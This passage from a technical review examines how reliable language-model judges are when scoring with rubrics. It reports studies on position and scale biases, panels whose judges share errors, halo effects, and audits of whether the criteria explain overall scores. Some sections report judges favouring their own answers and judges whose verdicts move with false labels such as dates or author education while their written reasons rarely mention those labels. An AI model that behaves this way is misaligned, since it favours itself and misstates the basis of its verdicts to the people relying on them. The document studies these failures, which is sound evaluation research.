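On IFEval, the nine open-weight models also judged the same answers in four formats: a verdict on one criterion at a time, verdicts on all criteria in one reply, a single score such as "2/3", and a choice between two answers. To compare the formats, the researchers took cases where one model's answer should have lost to another's and counted how often the judge gave it a win or a tie.

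Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in the other formats. Rubrics did not clearly improve on direct scoring. The researchers suggest that a judge more easily identifies and favours its own answer when it is shown next to a rival's.

Developers often judge each criterion in a separate call to limit halo effects, but this produced slightly more self-preference than judging all the criteria at once. The researchers suspect that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to excuse a failure in its own answer, but they did not test this.

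The judges saw the same criteria in every format, including pairwise comparison, so the experiment compares ways of applying written rules. It does not show what happens when an evaluator without rules is given them. Developers who switch from pairwise choices to rubric verdicts can expect less self-preference, but those who already ask for a direct score against a list of criteria have little reason to expect a gain from splitting that score up.

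### Panels of judges and the errors they share

If each judge favours itself, a vote among several should dilute the effect. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from the largest model of each family and took the majority verdict. On LiveCodeBench, the panel significantly lowered the ratio for four of its five members. For GPT-5's answers, the ratio was 4.18 with the panel and 20.15 when GPT-5 judged alone. On IFEval, no single member's reduction was significant.

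A ratio of 4.18 remains even though GPT-5 has only one of the panel's five votes. The panel can pass one of GPT-5's failures only if at least two models from other families also pass it, and those models are not judging their own answers. Part of GPT-5's original ratio must therefore come from failures that other judges also find hard to catch.

Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers looked at criteria that all twelve models had failed, so the correct verdict was always "not met". The five panel members agreed more than chance would predict about which of these failures to wrongly pass.

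Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much these shared errors cost a panel. Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel beat its best member by only 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and did worse than its best member on two others. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. These were classification tasks, not rubrics, and a developer needs known answers to find the best judge in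 the first place. A panel remains useful where nobody knows which judge to trust.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines whether a different kind of rubric judge makes different mistakes. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from 2026 on 5,003 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Both decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, which cost at least 16 times as much.

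The two kinds of judge mostly failed on the same cases. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded criteria. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Combining the judges into a jury was never significantly more accurate than using the most accurate judge alone.

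The right verdicts in this study are human labels, not the output of a program, so some of these "errors" are open to dispute. Among cases rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. On a set of learners' essays, raters used the top two levels in 36.3% of cases, but neither Jev nor any of the three language models did so in more than 4.2%. One explanation Rao and Callison-Burch consider is that the raters followed conventions the written criteria do not mention. If so, the fault is in the wording of the rules, and a panel of judges reading the same rules cannot correct it.

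### Subjective criteria

Experiments that use code to determine the right verdict show that a judge model can favour its own output even when a rule is unambiguous. But they cover only criteria that can be checked without a judge model, so they provide the least evidence about the subjective criteria for which developers rely on judge models most. Self-preference might be worse on subjective criteria because vagueness leaves more room for it, but this is hard to tell without a known right verdict.

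Pombal and colleagues studied the problem with HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria. They used the majority vote of five models, one from each family, in place of true verdicts. For each judge and each model it graded, they took the difference between the judge's score and the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average difference to allow for general leniency.

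By this measure GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. But five of the twelve self-preference ratios were below 1. The two lowest were 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout. Maverick's score for itself barely changed. Scout gained 2.6 points despite its low ratio, apparently because it failed more criteria than most models and so had more failures it could wrongly mark as passes.

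These results depend on which models vote on the reference verdict. GPT-oss-120B showed no self-preference, with a ratio of 1.00, when it had a vote. When the researchers removed its family from the vote, its ratio rose to 1.26, and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67. Judges that help define the right answer look less biased than they are. A bias shared by all five models would not appear in any of these figures, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that such biases exist.

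### Answers that someone has deliberately damaged

Researchers can know which way a score should move without knowing the right score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a model write pairs of replies to HealthBench conversations, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the reply and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's replies and 32.2% for another's. These results are a reason for caution about small judges, but they are weak evidence about strong ones because the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Some replies may also not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

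In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged whole answers on HealthBench and on WildBench, a more general benchmark, by negating sentences, deleting them at random, or adding irrelevant ones. Scores fell sharply as they negated more of an answer, so the verdicts do depend on meaning. Adding irrelevant sentences had much less effect, and it often took changes to more than 35% of the sentences to lower a score by a quarter. This weak effect may not be the judge's error, because even a perfect judge would ignore irrelevant text if no criterion penalised it.

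Missing criteria also explain most of the results in *When Rubrics Fail*. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single medical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, in otherwise unchanged answers. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the errors judged that about 80% could change a diagnosis or treatment. On HealthBench, the original and damaged versions most often received the same score. Counting each tie as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ties were also the most common result with two other graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2.

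Criteria that name a specific fact did help. In a separate test with highly specific rubrics, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that check facts, and ties on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%. But a rubric's author can write such a criterion only for an error they foresee. The researchers also tried adding a criterion for each type of error they had planted. With the one for fabricated evidence, the judge caught 90.6% of the fabrications but also often flagged genuine studies, especially those published after its training data ended.

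## Experiments that change something the rules call irrelevant

Researchers can also leave the answer alone and change something that should not affect its score, such as the order in which the prompt lists the criteria. Unlike damaging the answer, this keeps the true verdict gᵢ* fixed, so any systematic change in the judge's verdict is a change in its error, eᵢ. Researchers don't need to know the right verdict, so the method also works for subjective criteria.

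If changing something the rules call irrelevant moves a score from 4 to 3, at least one score is wrong, but the experiment can't show which. It also needs a control, because judge models sometimes give different scores on identical runs. Researchers have to repeat the unchanged prompt or use a design in which random variation would cancel out.

### The order of score options and criteria

A five-point criterion often comes with a description of each score, listed from 1 to 5. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that this makes scoring a multiple-choice question. They tested whether judges favour options in certain positions by giving six open-weight judges 2,816 scoring tasks from four datasets of chatbot answers, stories and news summaries. Each judge did every task ten times with the options in different orders, so that each score appeared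 twice in each position. A judge that ignored the order would on average pick each position 20% of the time, even if its scores varied randomly.

On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B picked each close to 20% of the time. Because the direction of the bias depends on the judge, no single layout can correct it for all of them. Shorter scales did not reliably help either, since Gemma-3-27B's bias was stronger with two options than with three or five.

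The order of the criteria also matters when a judge scores several at once. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria and found that position had a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference among option positions, but its criterion scores still moved by an average of 0.25 points on stories and 0.30 on summaries.

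A shift that raised every answer's score equally would not change the ranking. To test this, Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to the same prompt twice, once using scores from ten different option orders and once using scores from ten repeats of the usual order. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts. This may overstate the bias, because repeating one order nearly always gives an answer the same whole-number score, which leaves ties that averaging over different orders can break.

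### Reversing the scale

The numbers on a scale are only labels for the descriptions beside them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether judges treat them that way. Seven judges scored the same answers with 5 meaning "excellent" and again with 1 meaning "excellent". The researchers converted each reversed score s to 6 − s and checked whether it matched the normal one. They also ran the normal version twice, which allowed them to calculate

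excess disagreement = (agreement between two normal runs) − (agreement between a normal and a reversed run)

The table gives the results for five of the judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries. The last column comes from unrounded figures.

| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed runs agree | Excess disagreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
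| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

Gemma-4-31B repeats its own scores nearly perfectly when nothing changes, so reversing the scale lowers its agreement four times as much as it lowers GPT-5.4's. Without the control for repeated scoring, Gemma-4-31B would look almost as stable as GPT-5.4. Across all seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale lowered agreement further than repeated scoring alone in 34 of 35 combinations, and more than 2 points further in 30.

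On SummEval, six of the seven judges showed the smallest excess for consistency (whether a summary's claims match the source) and the largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge is steadier when it can check a criterion against a text. But on another benchmark, safety was among the most affected qualities despite fairly explicit criteria.

A scale on which 1 is the best score is unusual, and people might make mistakes with it too. The excess therefore measures how much the numerals influence a judge, not the error in an ordinary rubric. The scale's direction can still matter in practice. On BiGGen-Bench, where each task has its own rubric, reversing the scale changed the top-ranked system for two of the seven judges.

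### Judging criteria separately or together

A verdict on one criterion should not depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests this with four open-weight judges and three datasets of medical, scientific and general questions. Each judge assessed up to ten criteria per answer, first in separate calls and then all together.

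On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of criteria. Because each answer has many criteria, the full set of verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. Variation between runs can't explain this. Repeated runs of the same judge gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time. If chance changed 2% of verdicts independently, all the verdicts would still match for about 82% of answers with ten criteria (0.98¹⁰).

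The effect grew as the list of criteria got longer. On the scientific questions, which use a scale from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points when it judged two criteria together and 0.36 when it judged eight. When the researchers added irrelevant criteria from unrelated conversations, at least one of Qwen3-32B's scores changed for 80% of answers.

In one example, Qwen3-14B judged an answer about business ethics that cited no source. In separate calls, it gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality. When it judged both criteria together with readability, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. A halo effect would have pulled the scores towards each other, so this must be a different kind of interference.

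The paper's own results give only mixed support for treating the separate verdicts as the reliable ones. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 83.0% of HealthBench verdicts when it judged criteria separately and 81.5% when it judged them together. Qwen3-8B agreed less often when it judged them separately (72.9%) than together (77.3%). GPT-4.1 is only another judge model, so agreement with it doesn't establish accuracy, but the paper also accepts that related criteria may sometimes provide useful context. Separate calls may also increase self-preference, which was slightly higher with them in the experiments by Pombal and colleagues.

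### Qualities the rubric leaves out

A rubric may also draw a judge's attention away from qualities it does not mention. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, call this criteria loophole bias. Unlike in the design above, they kept the rubric the same and altered the answers, aiming to raise their scores without making them better. They counted how often the score rose by a set margin, and used unaltered answers as a baseline for ordinary variation.

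In creative writing, scores rose by that margin for 15% to 29% of altered answers, depending on the judge, compared with 4% to 19% of unaltered ones. The difference was between 8 and 12 percentage points for all five judges. In role-play, three general-purpose models showed no real increase. Li and colleagues call the bias negligible in role-play and credit the rubric, which deducts points for specific faults. However, the rate rose from 15% to 30% for QwQ-32B and from 13% to 25% for DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

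The judges had a rubric throughout, so these figures do not establish that the rubric caused the neglect. A second test, on 1,056 pairs of answers, compared judges with and without a rubric. On unaltered pairs, adding a rubric changed accuracy by between −0.25 and +3.28 percentage points. When the researchers altered the weaker answer in each pair, adding a rubric lowered accuracy for all six judges, by 0.11 to 2.21 points. Even the largest fall amounts to only about 23 pairs.

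A judge that ignores a quality missing from the rubric may be following instructions. This is correct if the rubric's writer left the quality out on purpose, as they might with originality. But if the writer failed to foresee it, as with many of the medical errors that Farrow and colleagues planted, the bias comes from the rules, and a judge that followed them more closely would make it worse.

### False labels and the reasons judges give

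Other experiments attach a false label to an answer, for example that it was written in 1950. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions from ELI5, a dataset drawn from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better item in each pair and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

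They report two measures:

verdict shift = (share of pairs where the judge picks the first item under one labelling) − (the same share after swapping the labels)

cue acknowledgement rate = (number of written reasons that mention the label) / (number of written reasons)

GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, a verdict shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Source labels also shifted GPT-4o's verdicts, by 18 points in favour of an answer attributed to an expert over one from an unknown source. The cue acknowledgement rate was zero for both judges under every label.

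The paper defines the verdict shift as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but the figure it reports is the difference in selection rates given above. If 20 of 100 verdicts flip one way and 16 flip the other, 36% of verdicts have changed but the reported shift is only 4 points. The researchers used settings meant to make outputs repeatable, but did not repeat identical prompts to measure ordinary variation. A shift of 4 points in 100 pairs could easily be noise, while a shift of 30 points is hard to explain as noise.

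*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels about the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the results for two kinds of label on the stories, with shifts in percentage points.

| Judge | Shift towards "2025" over "1950" | Reasons that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" author | Reasons that mention education |
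|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

The title overstates the result, because on ELI5 the labels often appeared in two of the judges' reasons. The date appeared in 46% of Gemma 3's reasons and 57% of Qwen3's, and education appeared in 58% and 76%. Their verdicts still shifted with the date, by 37 points for Gemma 3 and 32 for Qwen3. In those cases, a reader of the reasons could see at least part of the bias.

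A mention of a label is also poor evidence that the label influenced the verdict. Qwen3 referred to the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on ELI5, but its verdict shift was only 3 points. Across all six judges, labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction. A developer who searched the written reasons for signs of bias would therefore overestimate the effect of ethnicity on ELI5 and miss most of the effect of dates on LitBench.

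Some shifts are reasonable. A judge that can't verify a scientific explanation may have good grounds to trust a recent answer, or an expert's, over one from 1950. This defence is weaker for short stories, and it doesn't explain why the judge omits the label from its stated reasons.

These judges also had few explicit criteria. The prompt asked which response was "better overall, considering correctness and clarity", with no list of requirements, no separate verdict on each quality and no weights. Both studies therefore tested what this report calls holistic judges, and they do not establish how false labels affect a judge with a full rubric. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

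### Which of these biases a rubric adds

These two studies found that false labels can sway a judge that has no rubric. Adding a rubric might remove the effect, or the effect might return through the verdict on a criterion such as "accurate". Rubrics also add biases of their own, because the effects of criterion order, option order and judging criteria together can't occur without a rubric.

Scale direction is a borderline case of rules moving bias, because any judge that returns a number has a scale. Three of the five benchmarks in the study by Kim and colleagues used a single overall criterion, and reversing the scale changed those scores too. Replacing an overall score with several rubric scores therefore doesn't add a new kind of bias. However, a developer who switches from pairwise choices to a five-point rubric removes the judge's tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first or second,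 and may introduce a preference for the first or last score option.

The added biases may do less harm to rankings than false labels do. A label belongs to one answer, while all the answers usually get the same rubric in the same order. If Δ now stands for a change in how the rubric is presented, and the weights are fixed and there is no learned remainder, the gap between answers x and x′ changes by

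Σ wᵢ [Δeᵢ(x) − Δeᵢ(x′)]

If the new order moves both answers' scores equally, the gap between them stays the same and the ranking survives, although an answer could still cross a fixed pass mark. Xu and colleagues found that the top answer sometimes changed, which suggests that the effect often differs between answers. None of the three studies of presentation included a judge without a rubric, so they can't show whether a rubric adds more bias than it removes.

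### Remedies and what they leave

In tests by Xu and colleagues, telling a judge to ignore the order of the options left 99% of the bias in place, and writing the options as prose increased it by 21%. Of the prompt changes, giving worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias most, but 66% of it remained.

Averaging scores over balanced orders of the criteria cancels a fixed preference for certain positions by design, although each single score remains affected. It improved the correlation with human ratings by 0.02 to 0.08 in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never significantly reduced it. Random orders worked about as well. Three orders gave 70% of the gain from ten, while repeating the same order ten times gave 8% of it. Most of the disagreement with human ratings had other causes, since the correlations were still only between 0.26 and 0.51 after balancing.

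The evidence for averaging a normal and a reversed scale is weaker. Kim and colleagues found that it improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but averaging any two runs can reduce noise, so they also compared it with averaging two runs in the same direction. The mixture clearly beat both two normal runs and two reversed runs in none of the 20 settings. For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the mixture was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two normal runs but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed ones. Most of the gain over normal runs therefore apparently came from using the reversed scale.

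Training can make a judge less sensitive to the other criteria in its prompt. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, the judge assesses all the criteria together, and a slowly updated copy of the judge processes the analysis of each criterion without seeing the others. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's. On the scientific questions, Qwen3-8B originally gave all the same scores in joint and separate assessments for 22% of answers, and training raised this to 59%. Even in this setting, which had the highest share, at least one score still changed for 41% of answers. Qwen3-32B did not improve on HealthBench.

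More consistent judges were not always more accurate. The paper says that training preserved the quality of the judgements, but Qwen3-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 on joint HealthBench verdicts fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. If a judge misreads a criterion presented alone, this kind of training teaches it to misread that criterion when it is presented with others.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines several remedies in a system called RULERS. First, a language model turns a human rubric into a checklist, which stays fixed for every text in the task. Next, the judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A program checks the evidence where it can. Finally, the system uses 200 texts that people have already graded to fit a formula that estimates human scores from the results.

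RULERS agreed with human scores better than four other methods in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and judge. Unlike RULERS, the other methods had no access to the 200 graded texts, so Hong and colleagues also tested them with the same final adjustment that RULERS uses, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On one set of student essays, RULERS scored 0.71 and an adjusted holistic score reached 0.54. On summaries, RULERS scored 0.40 and an adjusted checklist scored 0.39, a difference well within the margin of error.

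Removing the quoted evidence lowered agreement by only 0.02 to 0.05, about the size of the statistical uncertainty. The quotations are mainly useful for auditing, because they let a reader find the passage behind a verdict. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the text, but that does not show that the quotation supports the verdict. Hong and colleagues say that qualities that depend on the whole text, or are only implicit in it, need stronger methods.

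They also reversed the order of the criteria and reworded the rubric, and found that RULERS's agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable. Individual scores could still have changed, since two different sets of scores can agree with human scores equally well. Locking the checklist ensures that every text is scored using the same wording in the same order. If that order favours some texts over others, the bias remains and is repeated each time the checklist is used.

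The final step also reintroduces learned judgement. Its formula uses squares and products of the scores for separate qualities, such as organisation and language, so no single weight shows how much each quality counts. Like the weights that Gaebler and colleagues fit to a model's rankings, the formula can pick up the leanings of whoever supplied the grades.

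## Audits of whether the criteria explain the overall score

The cue acknowledgement rate compares a judge's written reasons with its verdicts. A statistical audit uses a judge's scores on many answers to check whether the overall score follows from the scores on the separate criteria. This check matters most under implicit aggregation, where no formula connects the criteria to the overall score.

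### Style and the overall verdict in 2024

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) ran an early audit on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. A judge compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. The researchers asked the judge which answer it preferred on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and which it preferred overall. They expected a judge with no stated priorities to weight all five criteria equally.

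Averaged over four judges, models' overall scores correlated at 0.999 with their style scores, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness. The researchers concluded that judges implicitly reweight the criteria they receive.

However, a criterion's correlation with the overall score doesn't show how heavily the judges weighted it. Most models had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could explain little of the difference in their overall scores, even if the judges weighted it heavily. Style scores might also track overall scores because the judges' general impressions determined the style scores.

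A second experiment altered the answers of the top-scoring model. A sarcastic tone lowered its score by 96% and compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, but changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. This experiment provides better evidence because the researchers controlled what changed. However, a judge can penalise a factual error only if it detects it, and sarcasm is easy to detect. The 13% drop therefore reflects both whether the judge detected the errors and how much weight it gave them.

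### Schematic adherence

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, extended the audit to individual verdicts on the same benchmark. For each comparison i, the judge gives five criterion scores, fᵢ₁ to fᵢ₅, and an overall score oᵢ, all on a five-point scale. The researchers find the weights β that best predict the overall score:

oᵢ = β₀ + Σ βⱼ fᵢⱼ + εᵢ

The error εᵢ is whatever the weighted sum misses. The fit is

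R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ôᵢ is the predicted score and ō is the average score. R² is 1 if the criteria predict every overall score exactly, and 0 if they do no better than guessing the average each time. A second version of the formula adds squares and products of the criterion scores, which would capture a rule such as "style counts only if the answer is correct". The researchers call the higher of the two R² values schematic adherence.

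| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², with squares and products | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

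The ranges cover two sets of models. The researchers also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of the five criteria, and concluded that the judges barely distinguish between them. In their view, many popular judges fail to apply their rubrics as instructed.

### Other reasons for a poor fit

Feuer and colleagues told the judges to think about how to weight the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain", but the regression behind the table uses one set of weights for every question. This mismatch is one reason to expect an imperfect fit.

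Suppose a judge follows this instruction perfectly. Its overall score equals its correctness score on the half of the questions that are factual, and its style score on the half that are creative. If the two criterion scores are independent and have the same average and spread, the best fixed weights are 0.5 each and R² is 0.5. The audit would leave half the variance unexplained, although the judge did exactly what the researchers asked.

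This defence weakens when the criteria correlate. If the correlation between the two scores is ρ, the same example gives

R² = (1 + ρ) / 2

With ρ = 0.93, R² is 0.965. So if individual scores are as strongly correlated as the reported ranks, differences in weights between domains can explain very little of the poor fit.

The same arithmetic makes the paper's two main findings hard to combine. If one general impression drove all five criterion scores, it would presumably drive the overall score too, and the criterion scores would predict the overall score almost perfectly. A halo effect therefore raises schematic adherence. GPT-4o-mini's relatively high R² does not show that it assessed the criteria separately, and a halo effect alone cannot explain DeepSeek's low R².

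Random variation in a judge's scores can also lower the fit. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), a study of AI-generated hints, a judge scored the same items twice, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.672. If an overall score were that noisy, and the noise were unrelated to the criterion scores, no formula based on those scores could explain more than about 67% of its variance. The limit in the 2025 audit was probably higher, because the judges gave all six scores in one reply and some of the noise would affect both the criterion scores and the overall score.

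For DeepSeek without reasoning, the software also failed to extract 13% to 17% of the criterion scores and recorded "no preference" instead. If these failures were random and left the overall scores intact, and if the average verdict was close to a tie, they would lower the explained variance only from 100% to about 85%. Most of DeepSeek's unexplained variance must have another source.

That source could be a consideration outside the rubric or inconsistency, and the regression can't separate the two. To find a hidden bias, an auditor would have to check whether the errors εᵢ vary with a feature such as length or formatting. An unexplained share of 90% is a serious reliability problem, but it does not measure bias.

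### What conversion to Elo rankings hides

Arena-Hard-Auto reports a ranking of models, not individual verdicts. It converts the judge's preferences into wins and losses, counting a strong preference three times, and then fits a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each AI model a single strength s, so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

People often call such ratings Elo scores, after the chess rating system. When Feuer and colleagues repeated their regression on the converted scores, R² rose to 0.998. The criteria now seemed to explain almost all the variation in the scores, although the judge's individual verdicts had not changed.

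Much of this improvement is expected. Random errors shrink when the benchmark combines hundreds of verdicts on each model. GPT-4o-mini also judged only about a dozen models, and a formula with five adjustable weights can match a dozen scores fairly easily.

The ranking can be right despite the conversion, because noise that makes a single verdict unreliable may hardly affect an average over 500 questions. The same judge could therefore be adequate for ranking models but poor at scoring individual answers during training. But averaging does not remove a bias that consistently favours one model. If that bias affects the criterion scores as well as the total, the regression will fit well even though the ranking is wrong.

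### A larger audit with newer judges

The four judges in the 2025 audit are old by current standards. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on 50,013 pairs of answers. For each pair, each judge picked the better answer overall and, in separate calls, the answer with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or factual accuracy. The researchers then fitted weights that predict each judge's overall choices from its attribute verdicts.

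The fitted formulas predicted about 82% of overall choices, where guessing between two answers would get 50%. This percentage can't be compared directly with R², but the judges' choices were clearly far from arbitrary. Each judge's weights were also stable, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986 when the researchers split the data in half and fitted each half separately. The weights varied more between judges, correlating at only 0.609 on average. For example, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

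Cao and colleagues found that, among the 19 judges without severe position bias, two judges who chose different winners still agreed on an average of 85.9% of attribute comparisons. Agreement was lower on some important attributes, at 66.0% for whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% for factual accuracy. When two judges had clear verdicts on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases.

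This supports the 2024 claim about implicit reweighting better than the original correlations do, and it suggests that adding a rubric to the prompt is a weak way to control a judge's priorities. When the researchers gave four judges a rubric of six attributes, the judges agreed more often with the reference labels, but the attribute verdicts they had given earlier predicted their overall choices about 3 percentage points less well. Some of that drop could come from the judges reading the attributes differently once they had the rubric.

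Setting the weights directly worked better on average. Across all 21 judges, keeping the attribute verdicts but fitting new weights to the reference labels raised agreement with those labels from 66.48% to 71.97%. Cao and colleagues caution that fitted weights describe a judge's behaviour and may not match its internal computation.

### Measuring a halo effect

High correlations between criterion scores are poor evidence of a halo effect because good answers tend to be good in several ways. An answer with a strong argument often has strong grammar too. Auditors have to account for this before they attribute the correlation to the judge.

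In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested whether the criteria explain the overall score, using 12 judges and 2,377 student essays. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Of the essays, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five competencies. The other 1,400 came from ASAP, a public collection of English essays, each scored by two trained people.

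The analysis uses a many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of an essay from the harshness of its rater. Leaving out a small term for repeated runs, it is

log(P_k / P_k−1) = θ − α − δ − τ_k

P_k is the probability of a score in category k, θ is the quality of the essay, α is the severity of the rater, δ is the difficulty of the competency, and τ_k is the difficulty of moving up to category k from the one below. The model gives an expected score for each combination of rater, essay and competency. The residual is the actual score minus the expected one, in standardised units.

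Residual halo is the average correlation between one rater's residuals on different competencies. Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 for grammar and 120 for argument, but the judge gives 160 for both, so both residuals are positive. If this happens often, the judge's residual halo is high. A rater who sincerely disagrees with the others about several qualities of an essay will produce the same pattern, so a high value doesn't prove halo.

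The first comparison used judges' scores on the Brazilian essays and trained people's scores on the English ones. It suggested that the judges had more halo, by slightly more than the margin set in advance. To compare both groups on the same essays, Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score two of the English essay sets on the same traits as the human raters, and calculated everyone's residuals together.

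| Comparison | Residual halo of judges | Residual halo of trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on Brazilian essays, people on English essays | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on another |
| Same English essays, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same English essays, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people on either set, so there is no credible evidence that judges show more halo than trained raters. This doesn't establish that they show less. The human figures rose sharply between the two calculations, although the people's scores had not changed. One likely reason is that 11 judges and two people shared a single estimate of each essay's quality. The judges would dominate that estimate, so any general disagreement between people and judges would look like human halo.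 Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

Reducing halo can be worthwhile even if AI judges are no worse than people. In an exploratory test on 125 Brazilian essays, six inexpensive judges scored each competency in a separate call. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. This directly supports the common practice of using separate calls, although the test was small and about half the effect remained. Each call still included the whole essay, so a general impression could influence every score.

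A smaller halo effect also does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. In the 2025 audit of Arena-Hard-Auto, separate scoring changed the numbers considerably but left the ranking of models largely the same.

### Severity under the same rubric

The essay audit found a much larger effect in how harshly judges scored. Using the same rubric on the same Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B gave scores that averaged 30 points above the human reference, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 below it, a difference of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56.

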